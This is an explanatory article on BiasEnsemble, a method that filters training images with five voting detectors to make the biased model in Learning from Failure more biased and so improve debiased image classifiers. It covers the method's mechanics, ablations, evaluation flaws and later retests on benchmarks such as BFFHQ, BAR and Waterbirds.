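# BiasEnsemble: the paper "Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing" (AAAI 2023)

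## Dataset bias and the two-model method of removing it

BiasEnsemble is a method for training image classifiers on data in which a misleading feature almost always accompanies the right answer. Six researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and the company Kakao Enterprise introduced it, among them Jungsoo Lee, Jeonghoon Park and Jaegul Choo. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) builds on an existing technique that trains one model to rely on the misleading feature and uses that model's mistakes to train a second model not to. The researchers claim that earlier work neglected the first model, and that filtering its training images to make it more biased improves the second. The paper appeared in June 2023 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, in a special track on safe and robust AI. The preprint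 (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) has the same title and a supplement on data and training.

### Dataset bias

If most of the frogs in a training set sit in swamps, a classifier can do well in training by recognising swamps, even though the background doesn't define a frog. It may then fail to recognise a frog at a beach. Relying on the background can also cause false positives. In an example from *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022), most waterbirds appear over water, so a classifier that relies on the water may mistake a landbird over water for a waterbird.

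Dataset bias is a correlation between the class and a feature that does not define the class. In a dataset where most frogs appear in swamps, a frog in a swamp is a bias-aligned sample and a frog on a beach is a bias-conflicting sample. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines these terms more exactly, using an unintended decision rule such as "swamp means frog". An image is bias-aligned if the rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not, so a heron in a swamp is also bias-conflicting. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same terms.

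Ordinary validation does little to reveal the problem. If 99% of the images are bias-aligned, a classifier that uses only the background is 99% accurate on held-out images from the same source.

Bias labels record which misleading feature each image has, so a developer could use them to find the rare images and give them more weight. But the labels are expensive, and before anyone can make them, somebody has to notice the bias and annotators have to understand it well enough to label it. Nam and colleagues point to classifiers that relied on texture where people would look at shape, a bias that researchers established by synthesising images with altered textures. Nam and colleagues also built a dataset of human actions that correlate with places. Their photographs had no usable place labels, so they paid crowd workers to answer a series of yes-or-no questions about each picture and draw a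 box around the evidence for the place. They needed this labelling even though the finished set had only 2,595 images and they had already decided which six places mattered. Label-free methods try to avoid the work of identifying and labelling the bias.

### Learning from Failure

Lee, Park and colleagues mainly add their filter to Learning from Failure (LfF), a label-free method by Nam and colleagues. LfF trains two neural networks side by side, a biased model (f_B) and a debiased model (f_D), the one the developer wants in the end. Instead of using labels, it assumes that the misleading feature is easier to learn than the real one.

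Nam and colleagues supported the assumption by swapping the roles of two features in Colored MNIST, a version of a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each digit has a usual colour. When 99% of the training images followed that pairing, a network trained to name the digit got 50.34% right on a test set without the pairing, compared with 96.41% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the misleading feature, accuracy was 99.97%. So a strong correlation hurt accuracy only when the misleading feature was the easier one to learn.

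They also tracked the loss during training. The loss is the number that training minimizes, usually cross entropy, which equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. On bias-aligned images, the loss quickly fell to near zero. On bias-conflicting images, it first rose as the network became more confidently wrong about them, and it began to fall only after the loss on the aligned images was near zero. When the misleading feature was the harder one to learn, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

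This gives LfF its opening. Early in training, a high loss is a sign that an image conflicts with the bias. The sign fades, however, because a network in ordinary training goes on to fit the conflicting images as well. LfF therefore trains the biased model with a different loss, generalized cross entropy (GCE):

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here q is a hyperparameter greater than 0 and at most 1. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced this loss for a different problem, training on data with wrong labels. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches cross entropy. At q = 1 it becomes 1 − p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. That loss is robust to wrong labels, but training with it is slow on hard datasets. Values of q in between give up some of the robustness for faster training.

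LfF depends on the loss's gradient, which determines how far each image moves the model's parameters. The gradient of cross entropy is −1/p times the gradient of p, and the gradient of GCE is −p^(q−1) times the gradient of p. GCE therefore multiplies each image's cross-entropy gradient by p^q.

As an invented example, suppose the biased model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for an image of a frog in a swamp and 0.1 for an image of a frog on a beach. With q = 0.7, the value that Nam and colleagues adopted from Zhang and Sabuncu, the factor is 0.9^0.7 = 0.93 for the swamp image and 0.1^0.7 = 0.20 for the beach image. The swamp image therefore keeps nearly all of its influence on the model, while the beach image loses four fifths.

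The beach frog still has some influence under GCE. Cross entropy favours hard images. Its gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the correct class, before conversion into probabilities, has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 for the swamp frog and 0.9 for the beach frog. GCE reduces these to about 0.09 and 0.18, so the beach frog still counts for roughly twice as much as any single swamp frog. But there are 99 swamp frogs to one beach frog, so the beach frog's share of the total is only about 2% under GCE, down from about 8% under cross entropy. The BiasEnsemble filter targets this remaining share.

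A model trained this way does well on bias-aligned images and badly on the others. On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues found that their biased model reached 100% accuracy on bias-aligned images but was close to random guessing on bias-conflicting ones. A normally trained network got about half of the bias-conflicting images right.

LfF turns the difference into a weight for each image x:

w(x) = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D)

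CE_B is the biased model's cross-entropy loss on the image and CE_D is the debiased model's. The debiased model trains on ordinary cross entropy multiplied by w(x). Continuing with invented numbers, suppose the biased model has a loss of 0.05 on the swamp frog and the debiased model has a loss of 0.5. The weight is 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.09. If the losses on the beach frog are 4 and 1, its weight is 4 / 5 = 0.8, almost nine times the swamp frog's.

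Whether that is enough depends on how rare beach frogs are. If there are 99 swamp frogs for every beach frog, with these same losses, the beach frog gets about 8% of the total weight, up from 1% without weighting. If the biased model fit the swamp frogs more closely, with a loss of 0.005 on each, their weights would drop to about 0.01 and the beach frog's share would rise to about 45%. Low weights on the common images therefore matter a good deal, and they come from a biased model that fits those images very closely.

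Both models train at the same time. At each step, the procedure draws a batch of images, updates the biased model with GCE, computes the weights and updates the debiased model. To keep training stable, Nam and colleagues compute w(x) from a running average of the losses.

They also tested how much the method depends on GCE by training the biased model with cross entropy instead. On Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned images, the debiased model's accuracy on the unbiased test set fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, about what plain training achieves. Their explanation is that a model trained with cross entropy partly learns the digits as well as the colours, so its losses no longer separate bias-aligned images from the rest. This result came three years before the AAAI paper and is good evidence that the debiased model's accuracy depends heavily on how biased the first model is.

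Zhang and Sabuncu designed the GCE loss to make a network ignore images with wrong labels, which suggests a weakness in LfF. LfF gives high weights to the images that its biased model ignores, and these weights depend only on the losses, not on the reasons for them. A wrongly labelled photograph of a frog can therefore get the same weight as a correctly labelled photograph of a frog on a beach.

### What DisEnt adds

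Giving rare images more weight does not add new ones to the dataset. If there are only a few dozen images of frogs on beaches, a network can memorise them without learning what frogs look like. *BiasEdit* (2026) identifies this risk of overfitting as a limitation of weighting methods.

*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Choo's group, found that on Colored MNIST the variety of bias-conflicting images mattered more than how often they were repeated. In one run, half of every batch was bias-conflicting, but the images came from a dataset with only 1% of them, and accuracy was 67.19%. In another, only 1% of each batch was bias-conflicting, but the images were more varied because they came from a dataset with 5% of them, and accuracy was 77.97%.

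DisEnt keeps the GCE loss and the weight w(x) from LfF and adds artificial variety. It has two encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. One learns the features that define the class, and the other learns the misleading ones. After 10,000 training steps, DisEnt starts shuffling the misleading features among the images in a batch, so that the shape of one digit is combined with the colour of another. These combinations exist only as lists of numbers, but they serve as additional bias-conflicting samples. DisEnt waits to shuffle because doing so mostly adds noise until the encoders have separated the two kinds of feature. It still depends on a biased component, and BiasEnsemble can provide filtered data for training that component, as it does for LfF.

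### The four datasets

Lee, Park and colleagues tested their filter on four datasets, each in versions with different shares of bias-conflicting images. Their more detailed analyses use the versions in which about 1% of images are bias-conflicting.

| Dataset | Class | Misleading feature | Bias-aligned training images | Bias-conflicting training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 54,509 | 491 |
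| BFFHQ | age (young or old) | gender | 19,008 | 192 |
| Dogs & Cats | animal | colour | 8,037 | 80 |
| BAR | action | background | 1,761 | 14 |

Colored MNIST is synthetic. The researchers chose ten colours and gave each digit one as its usual colour, such as red for 0. The other three datasets consist of photographs.

Kim, Lee and Choo (2021) introduced BFFHQ in *BiaSwap*, selecting the faces from a public collection of 70,000 portraits. "Young" means aged 10 to 29 and "old" means 40 to 59. In the training set, nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men.

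Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced the colour bias in Dogs & Cats in *Learning Not to Learn*. They sorted 25,000 pet photographs from an online competition by the animal's colour, then built one training set of bright dogs and dark cats and another of dark dogs and bright cats. The competition had never released the labels for its test images, so they used a separate network's predictions instead. Lee, Park and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the labelled photographs into new training, validation and test sets.

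Nam and colleagues hired crowd workers for BAR (biased action recognition), a dataset that pairs six actions with typical places, such as climbing with rock walls and pole vaulting with the sky. The original training set had no bias-conflicting images, so Lee, Park and colleagues made new versions that include some. The version with only fourteen such images has just over two per action on average.

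The paper calls the test sets for all four datasets unbiased, but they are built in two different ways. The Colored MNIST test set mixes digits and colours without the training correlation, so some of its images are bias-aligned by chance. The test sets for BFFHQ, Dogs & Cats and BAR leave out bias-aligned images. For BFFHQ, this practice comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues, who sensibly reasoned that half of a balanced two-class test set is bias-aligned, so a classifier that uses only gender would score 50% on the whole set but 0% on the bias-conflicting half.

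The drawback is that accuracy on these three datasets does not measure how a method performs on the common, bias-aligned images, where LfF can do much worse than plain training. When Kim, Lee and Choo tested LfF on BFFHQ with 99% bias-aligned training images, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 51.03% under plain training to 55.61%, but lowered accuracy on bias-aligned faces from 98.60% to 59.85%.

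## How BiasEnsemble makes the biased model more biased, and why

The GCE loss weakens the influence of bias-conflicting images on LfF's biased model but does not remove it. To see how much the remaining influence matters, Lee, Park and colleagues compared two versions of LfF on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ. The biased model trained with GCE as usual in one version, while in the other it trained with cross entropy and had the true bias labels.

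A fully biased model should score high on a test set with the same correlation as the training data and low on a test set without it. On the test set without the correlation, the GCE model scored higher than the model with labels, which suggests that it had learned some of the real task. Its sample weights separated the two kinds of image less well, and the debiased model was less accurate.

This comparison doesn't establish the cause, because the two biased models differed in their loss function as well as in their access to labels. The researchers also simply assumed that the model with labels was perfectly biased. Their next experiment is more convincing because they changed only the images.

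### Removing images with the labels in hand

The researchers removed chosen fractions of each kind of image from the biased model's training set. The debiased model still trained on all the images, and the biased model used cross entropy throughout. The last three columns give the debiased model's accuracy on the unbiased test set.

| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
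|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

On BFFHQ, removing four fifths of the bias-conflicting images, about 154 of 19,200 faces, raised accuracy from 62.10% to 79.36%. Part of this gain only makes up for the use of cross entropy, since standard LfF with GCE scores 69.24% on the same data, but the gain over standard LfF is still about ten points. An early version of the preprint, *BiasEnsemble* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022), also reports results for 80% and 40%, and accuracy rose at every step on all three datasets.

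Removing bias-aligned images had the opposite effect. With the conflicting faces held at 20%, cutting the aligned ones to 20% as well lowered BFFHQ accuracy from 79.36% to 69.12%. The biased model probably fits the aligned images less closely when it has fewer of them to learn from, which raises their weights. A useful filter therefore has to remove most of the bias-conflicting images while keeping nearly all of the aligned ones.

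The first and last rows have the same mix of images, about 1% bias-conflicting, yet the last row is better on all three datasets, by 4.7 to 7.7 points. So the proportion of conflicting images can't be the whole explanation. The researchers describe these images as noise. For a model that is supposed to learn swamps, a frog on a beach is much like a wrong label. Memorisation probably matters too. If the biased model trains on one beach photograph for long enough, it can memorise the photograph without learning anything general about frogs, and the photograph's weight then falls. This can't happen if the biased model never trains on the photograph.

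### The filter

In practice there are no bias labels, so BiasEnsemble has to guess which images conflict with the bias. It relies on the same assumption as LfF, that a network learns the misleading feature first. The procedure is:

1. Train five detectors on the whole training set with GCE, from different random starting points, for 1,000 steps each.
2. For each image, count a detector's vote as "aligned" if it gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.99.
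3. Keep the images with three or more such votes. They form the bias-amplified set, D_A.
4. Train the biased model on D_A with cross entropy, and train the debiased model on all the images, using LfF's weights.

In symbols, with p_i(x) for the probability that detector i gives the correct class of image x:

vote_i(x) = 1 if p_i(x) ≥ τ, otherwise 0

x is in D_A if vote_1(x) + … + vote_M(x) ≥ ⌈M/2⌉

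Here τ is the threshold, 0.99, and M is the number of detectors. With M = 5, M/2 rounds up to 3. The biased model learns only from the images in D_A, but it still computes a loss for the others because the debiased model needs a weight for every image.

The detectors have the same architecture as the biased model. Training them one after another reuses the same memory and adds 5,000 steps to a main training run of 50,000. The AAAI text gives 500 steps per detector rather than 1,000, but Lee, Park and colleagues count 5,000 extra steps in their supplement, which fits the higher figure.

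Suppose the five detectors give a photograph of a young woman in BFFHQ probabilities of 0.998, 0.996, 0.992, 0.95 and 0.70 for "young". The photograph gets three votes and stays. The fourth detector counts against it, even with a probability of 0.95. A photograph of a young man with long hair might get 0.995, 0.991, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. It gets only two votes, so the filter drops it.

On the real BFFHQ data, an average of 92.22% of the bias-aligned images and 24.37% of the bias-conflicting ones survive. That is about 17,529 of 19,008 aligned faces and 47 of 192 conflicting faces, so the conflicting share falls from 1% to about 0.27%. The results vary a good deal between datasets:

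| Dataset | Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Conflicting share before | Conflicting share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.42% (about 7 of 491) | 0.89% | 0.01% |
| BFFHQ | 92.22% | 24.37% (about 47 of 192) | 1.00% | 0.27% |
| Dogs & Cats | 88.60% | 9.50% (about 8 of 80) | 0.99% | 0.11% |
| BAR | 98.39% | 51.42% (about 7 of 14) | 0.79% | 0.41% |

The filter is a crude way to find bias-conflicting images. *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024), a later paper from Choo's group that reuses the filter, reports that on BFFHQ it rejects about ten aligned images for every conflicting one. Its researchers looked at aligned faces that the detectors had repeatedly mistaken for conflicting ones, and most had heavy shade, blur, odd saturation or unusual makeup. They argue that an atypical appearance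 makes it harder for a network to recognize gender early in training.

These mistakes do limited damage in BiasEnsemble because the debiased model still trains on the rejected images. The biased model can also classify most aligned faces it has never seen. After filtering, it correctly classifies 98.9% of the images in a BFFHQ test set with the same correlation as the training data.

### Did the biased model become more biased?

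Lee, Park and colleagues checked this directly by testing the biased model at the end of training, with and without the filter.

| Dataset | Test set with the correlation: LfF | Same test set: LfF with filter | Test set without the correlation: LfF | Same test set: LfF with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 88.38% | 99.10% | 15.02% | 13.29% |
| BFFHQ | 99.50% | 98.90% | 55.84% | 37.96% |
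| Dogs & Cats | 96.18% | 94.35% | 36.30% | 13.42% |
| BAR | 98.33% | 96.00% | 69.07% | 53.53% |

The gap between the two test sets widened on every dataset, for example from 43.66 to 60.94 points on BFFHQ. On the BFFHQ test set without the correlation, a model that used only gender would score 0%. LfF's biased model scored 55.84%, so it was far from relying on gender alone. The filter lowered this score to 37.96%, a clear improvement, but the model had still learned a good deal about age.

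Colored MNIST shows a different pattern. Accuracy on images without the correlation was already near the 10% or so that colour alone would give, and it barely changed. Accuracy on images with the correlation rose, and its standard deviation between runs fell from 14.61 points to 0.05. Apparently the GCE model sometimes failed to fit even these common images. BiasEnsemble changes both the training set and the loss, and the switch to cross entropy may partly explain the improvement because GCE can be slow to train.

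The researchers also tracked the sample weights during training on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, and found that the filter widened the difference between the weights of conflicting and aligned images. They conclude that the debiased model improves because the biased model is more biased. This seems right, though the controlled removal is better evidence because the loss function stayed the same.

### Why five detectors

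One detector is enough to improve on LfF, but five give more reliable results. On Dogs & Cats, going from one detector to five raised the debiased model's accuracy from 76.98% to 81.52% and reduced the standard deviation over five runs from 6.63 to 1.13 points.

The extra detectors help mainly by keeping more bias-aligned images. On BFFHQ, one detector kept 84.51% of the aligned faces and five kept 92.22%, while the share of conflicting faces kept was almost the same (24.47% and 24.37%). On Colored MNIST, the share of aligned images kept rose from 84.10% to 99.96%. Five detectors removed more conflicting images than one on the three datasets other than BFFHQ, but on BAR the difference was about one photograph.

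The researchers' explanation is that a bias such as gender consists of several visual cues, and each detector picks up only some of them. They examined the BFFHQ detectors with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. In their examples, one detector relied on the area around the mouth, where lip makeup or a moustache could indicate gender. Two relied mainly on hair, and two on the nose and eyes.

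They also measured which parts of the face each detector focused on. For each detector, they took the pixels with a Grad-CAM value above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used an existing map of each face to calculate what fraction of each facial part those pixels covered. Coverage was high on the lips and mouth for the first detector, and on the eyes and eyebrows for the fifth. If detectors do specialise in this way, majority voting should keep young women with short hair, for instance, even though a detector that relies on hair would reject them. That fits the larger number of aligned faces that remain.

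Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not which features it uses there. The skin around the eyes shows age as well as gender, so a detector that relies on the eyes might be learning some of the real task. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* does support the general point about random starting points. It found that biased classifiers with different starting points disagree about bias-conflicting images, and that a committee of them identifies such images more precisely than a single classifier.

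### Alternatives to the other choices

The researchers tried several variants of the method with LfF. Each figure is the debiased model's accuracy on the unbiased test set, averaged over five runs.

| Variant | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF, no filter | 76.81% | 69.24% | 71.72% | 70.16% |
| No filter, five biased models averaged | 66.73% | 69.14% | 71.90% | 71.77% |
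| No filter, five debiased models averaged | 78.71% | 70.49% | 74.70% | 72.09% |
| One detector | 79.51% | 71.52% | 76.98% | 71.63% |
| Five detectors, votes used as weights | 80.63% | 73.36% | 81.20% | 71.60% |
| Five detectors, stricter voting | 80.51% | 70.00% | 76.86% | 71.84% |
| Five detectors, majority vote (BiasEnsemble) | 81.17% | 75.08% | 81.52% | 73.36% |

Lee, Park and colleagues tested whether BiasEnsemble works simply because it uses more models. They trained five biased models alongside the debiased one, without a filter, and computed the weights from the biased models' average predictions. Accuracy barely changed on BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats, rose slightly on BAR and fell by ten points on Colored MNIST. All five models still trained on the conflicting images, so they all eventually learned some of the real task. Averaging five debiased models improved accuracy on every dataset,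 but by less than the filter did, and it requires running all five models whenever the classifier is in use.

A softer version of BiasEnsemble weights each image by the fraction of detectors that label it "aligned", instead of dropping images. For example, a conflicting image that one of five detectors labels "aligned" keeps a fifth of its influence on the biased model. This version came within 0.6 points of BiasEnsemble on Colored MNIST and Dogs & Cats, and within 1.8 points on the other two datasets. Dropping images outright seems to help modestly but not to be essential.

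Without a filter, GCE is a better loss for the biased model than cross entropy, as Nam and colleagues had found. In the controlled removal experiment, training the biased model with cross entropy on all the images gave accuracy 7 to 19 points below standard LfF, which uses GCE. BiasEnsemble nevertheless uses GCE only for the detectors, not for the biased model. This is probably because GCE gives little weight to difficult images, and most of the difficult images left after filtering are aligned ones that the biased model should fit.

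BiasEnsemble beat LfF on every dataset at all five thresholds tested, which ranged from 0.9 to 0.999. The smallest gain was 1.12 points, on BAR at 0.999. This matters because a developer without bias labels has no easy way to tune the threshold. The chosen value, 0.99, was the best of the five on all four datasets. Since these are test-set results, the main figures may be slightly inflated, although even the worst threshold gave 72.32% on BFFHQ.

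The supplement describes a stricter voting rule that treats an image as bias-conflicting only if all five detectors do. That rule would drop fewer images than majority voting, but the reported results show many more dropped, with only 57.48% of aligned faces and 2.29% of conflicting faces kept on BFFHQ. These figures fit the opposite rule, which keeps an image only if all five detectors vote "aligned", so the researchers probably used that one.

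The stricter rule left the biased model with about 10,926 aligned faces and only four conflicting ones. This set is much purer than the one majority voting produces, but accuracy was 70.00%, less than one percentage point above LfF with no filter. The number of lost images does not fully explain this, because in the controlled removal, a biased model with 60% of the aligned faces and 20% of the conflicting ones led to 75.88% accuracy.

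The difference may come from which faces were removed. The controlled experiment presumably removed faces at random, while the stricter filter removes unusual ones, and a biased model trained only on typical faces could have high losses on the rest. This explanation is tentative, because on Dogs & Cats stricter voting did much better than the similar controlled removal (76.86% against 63.86%).

### The conflicting images that remain

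Lee, Park and colleagues acknowledge that the filter misses some bias-conflicting images, which they consider unavoidable without bias labels, but argue that it removes enough bias-conflicting images to help. This fairly describes the results on Colored MNIST and Dogs & Cats, where seven or eight such images remain.

On BAR, about half of them remain, so the biased model can still learn to fit about seven of the fourteen photographs that the debiased model most needs to emphasise. LfF's biased model also scored highest on BAR for images without the correlation, at 69.07%. Because BAR is so small, the researchers started from a pretrained network instead of a random one. Such a network may recognise actions almost as early as backgrounds, in which case a short training run would do little to distinguish the two kinds of image.

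## What the filter gained, in the paper and in later tests

Lee, Park and colleagues added the filter to both LfF and DisEnt, and accuracy rose on all four datasets, even BAR. The table shows accuracy on the unbiased test sets when about 1% of the training images are bias-conflicting.

| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 51.14% | 60.96% | 48.06% | 70.55% |
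| LfF | 76.81% | 69.24% | 71.72% | 70.16% |
| LfF with filter | 81.17% | 75.08% | 81.52% | 73.36% |
| DisEnt | 79.99% | 66.00% | 65.74% | 70.33% |
| DisEnt with filter | 82.11% | 73.48% | 80.74% | 73.29% |

The largest gain from the filter is 15 points, for DisEnt on Dogs & Cats. With the filter, LfF does at least as well as DisEnt on all three photographic datasets, so DisEnt's artificial variety seems to add little there once the biased model is good. On BAR, LfF and DisEnt beat plain training only with the filter.

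The researchers also varied the share of bias-conflicting images between 0.5% and 5%. Average accuracy rose in all 24 comparisons, counting every version of every dataset. Some gains were within the normal variation between runs, such as those of 0.39 points for LfF and 0.24 for DisEnt on Colored MNIST at 5%.

On BFFHQ at 5%, both debiasing methods did worse than plain training, which scored 82.88%. LfF scored 79.80% and DisEnt 80.68%. The filter raised both above plain training, LfF to 85.48% and DisEnt to 84.84%. This version has 960 bias-conflicting faces, which is probably enough for LfF's biased model to learn a good deal about age, and that would distort LfF's sample weights.

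### Methods that know more about the bias

ReBias, a method from 2020, needs the type of bias to be known in advance. Its auxiliary network processes only small patches of an image, so it picks up colour and texture. On Colored MNIST, ReBias outscored both filtered methods at three of the four shares. At 5% it scored 96.45%, against 90.15% for DisEnt with the filter. But ReBias used a convolutional network there and the other methods used a simpler network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from knowing the bias.

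On BAR at 1%, ReBias scored 73.04%, and both filtered methods scored higher by about a third of a point or less. That gap is too small to rank them, since ReBias's standard deviation was 1.04 points. On Dogs & Cats, where the misleading feature is colour, ReBias scored a surprisingly low 48.70% at 1%, hardly better than plain training.

The researchers also tested two methods that train with bias labels, Learning Not to Learn (from the paper that introduced the Dogs & Cats bias) and EnD (2021). Both are weak competitors, scoring 62.64% and 60.88% on BFFHQ at 1%, against 60.96% for plain training. In the controlled removal experiment, LfF reached 79.36% on the same data with labels, so beating these two methods doesn't show that the filter can replace labels.

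### How the researchers measured accuracy

Lee, Park and colleagues took the best test-set accuracy the model reached in each run, then averaged over five runs. In effect, they used the test labels to decide when to stop training. This inflates the reported accuracy of every method, especially those whose accuracy fluctuates during training. A developer without bias labels, and so without a test set free of the correlation, couldn't choose a stopping point this way.

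The BFFHQ, Dogs & Cats and BAR test sets contain no bias-aligned images, so the choice of stopping point also ignores accuracy on those images. *BiasEdit* criticises this kind of selection. In its tests, SelecMix, which blends pairs of training images, had the highest accuracy on bias-conflicting images on three datasets but did much worse on bias-aligned ones.

The five detectors add 5,000 training steps, so the researchers also trained LfF and DisEnt for 5,000 extra steps without the filter. LfF improved on all four datasets, going from 71.72% to 75.06% on Dogs & Cats, so the results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that the extra steps alone bring no gain. The next table compares the filter's reported gains, in percentage points, with its gains over the longer runs.

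| Dataset | LfF: reported gain | LfF: gain at equal steps | DisEnt: reported gain | DisEnt: gain at equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 4.36 | 4.21 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| BFFHQ | 5.84 | 4.38 | 7.48 | 7.33 |
| Dogs & Cats | 9.80 | 6.46 | 15.00 | 12.80 |
| BAR | 3.20 | 1.52 | 2.96 | 3.17 |

The gains at equal steps are the fairer comparison. If anything, they slightly understate the filter's benefit, because a detector step trains one network while an LfF step trains two. Some of the difference between the columns may be due to chance. LfF's accuracy on Dogs & Cats had a standard deviation of about five points between runs, so a rise of 3.34 points isn't strong evidence that longer training helps. The filter still improves accuracy in every case, though only by a little on BAR with LfF.

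### A retest on the same datasets

In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues at Fudan University (2024) retested LfF with and without the filter. They used the four original datasets and Corrupted CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Its misleading feature is the type of image damage, such as blur or noise, that usually accompanies each class. The figures are averages over three runs.

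| Dataset | LfF, 1% conflicting | With filter, 1% | LfF, 5% conflicting | With filter, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.29% | 80.90% | 83.96% | 90.28% |
| BFFHQ | 72.33% | 73.53% | 80.27% | 87.40% |
| Dogs & Cats | 71.17% | 78.87% | 85.83% | 88.60% |
| BAR | 68.30% | 71.70% | 80.25% | 82.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 34.33% | 30.72% | 53.04% | 57.93% |

The filter helped again on all four original datasets in later tests, which is good evidence that the effect is real, but the gains differed in size from the paper's. On BFFHQ at 1%, the gain was 1.20 points, compared with 5.84 in the paper, and was smaller than the standard deviation of either result. On Colored MNIST at 5%, it was 6.32 points, compared with 0.39 in the paper.

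On BAR, the filter's effect varied widely between actions, which the average doesn't show. At 1%, the filter raised accuracy by about ten points for climbing and eleven for pole vaulting, but lowered it by about four for diving and six for fishing. The training set has so few conflicting photographs that the result for one action may depend on which one or two of them the filter removes.

The first clear failure was on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the filter lowered LfF's accuracy by 3.61 points at 1% and by 7.32 points at 0.5%, although it helped at 2% and 5%. One possible reason, apparently untested, is that 1,000 steps are too few for the detectors to become 99% confident about many of these images. The filter would then throw out aligned images along with the conflicting ones.

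Wang and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, which does use bias labels. During training it gives the network a ready-made code for each image's misleading feature, so that the network has less need to learn that feature itself. At 1%, this method beat LfF with the filter by one to three points on the original datasets, so the lack of labels lowered accuracy only slightly there. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it scored 47.52%, almost 17 points more than LfF with the filter.

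### Waterbirds

Park, Chung and colleagues (2024) built a new method on top of the filter in *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing*, which shares three authors with the BiasEnsemble paper. They copied the BFFHQ and BAR results for older methods from that paper, so only their Waterbirds results are a new test of the filter.

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water. Half of the test images are bias-aligned. The researchers averaged the accuracy for landbirds and waterbirds. They also measured accuracy on aligned and conflicting images separately and reported the lower of the two. These are the results at 1%:

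| Method | Average accuracy | Lower of aligned and conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 58.07% | 24.78% |
| LfF | 61.78% | 59.07% |
| LfF with filter | 62.58% | 55.53% |
| DisEnt | 60.05% | 47.02% |
| DisEnt with filter | 54.10% | 28.35% |
| Park and colleagues' method | 65.22% | 63.05% |

For LfF, the gain in average accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs, and the lower score fell. The lower score also fell at the other three shares, most sharply at 5%, from 58.05% to 48.48%. The filter hurt DisEnt badly, leaving it close to guessing. The drop is too large to be chance, and DisEnt did worse with the filter at every share, but the cause is unclear.

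Park and colleagues gained more from the filter by using the images it rejects. Their method pairs each training image with a probable bias-conflicting image of the same class, looks for features the two share, and strengthens them in the debiased model. For a waterbird over water and a waterbird over land, the shared features should be parts of the bird.

The pairing works only if the second image is bias-conflicting, and most images that the filter rejects are not. The researchers therefore track the biased model's loss on each rejected image and discard the image if the loss falls during training. On BFFHQ, 95.63% of the images with a falling loss were bias-aligned. This second check reduced the number of aligned images per conflicting image from about ten to slightly less than one. However, only half of the conflicting faces remained on the list, down from about three quarters.

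Accuracy on BFFHQ rose as the list improved, from 71.04% when the partners came from the whole training set to 75.64% when they came from the filter's rejects and 77.08% after the second check. Giving more weight to the partners most likely to be conflicting raised it to 77.56%. With a list of exactly the right images, the method reached 81.40%, so better detection could still have raised accuracy.

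### When few images carry the bias

All the tests so far use data in which nearly every image either follows the bias or breaks it. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real data are rarely like this. They describe bias with two quantities. The magnitude of a feature's bias is how far the feature shifts the odds of each class:

magnitude(a) = Σ P(class) × log [P(class) / P(class given feature a)]

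The sum runs over all classes. Suppose ten digits are equally common. If 98% of the images with a red background show the same digit, and the other nine digits share the rest equally, the magnitude for red is about 3.2, using natural logarithms. If that share is 50%, the magnitude is about 0.37. If all ten digits are equally common among the red images, it is zero.

The prevalence of bias is the share of examples that have any feature with a magnitude above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 1 in the usual benchmarks. It was 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs in which skateboarders are mostly male, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of risk scores for convicted criminals.

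They also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence. Suppose half of the images in a two-class dataset show frogs and only 8% show swamps, always with a frog. A swamp then guarantees that the image shows a frog. But 42 of the 92 images without a swamp in every hundred also show frogs, so the absence of a swamp is very weak evidence of the class. For both the presence and the absence of swamps to be strongly misleading, swamps have to be about as common as frogs. The benchmarks' makers built them to meet this condition.

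This seems right, but the condition can occur in practice. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has much the same pattern as the benchmarks when the task is to recognise heavy makeup and the misleading feature is gender.

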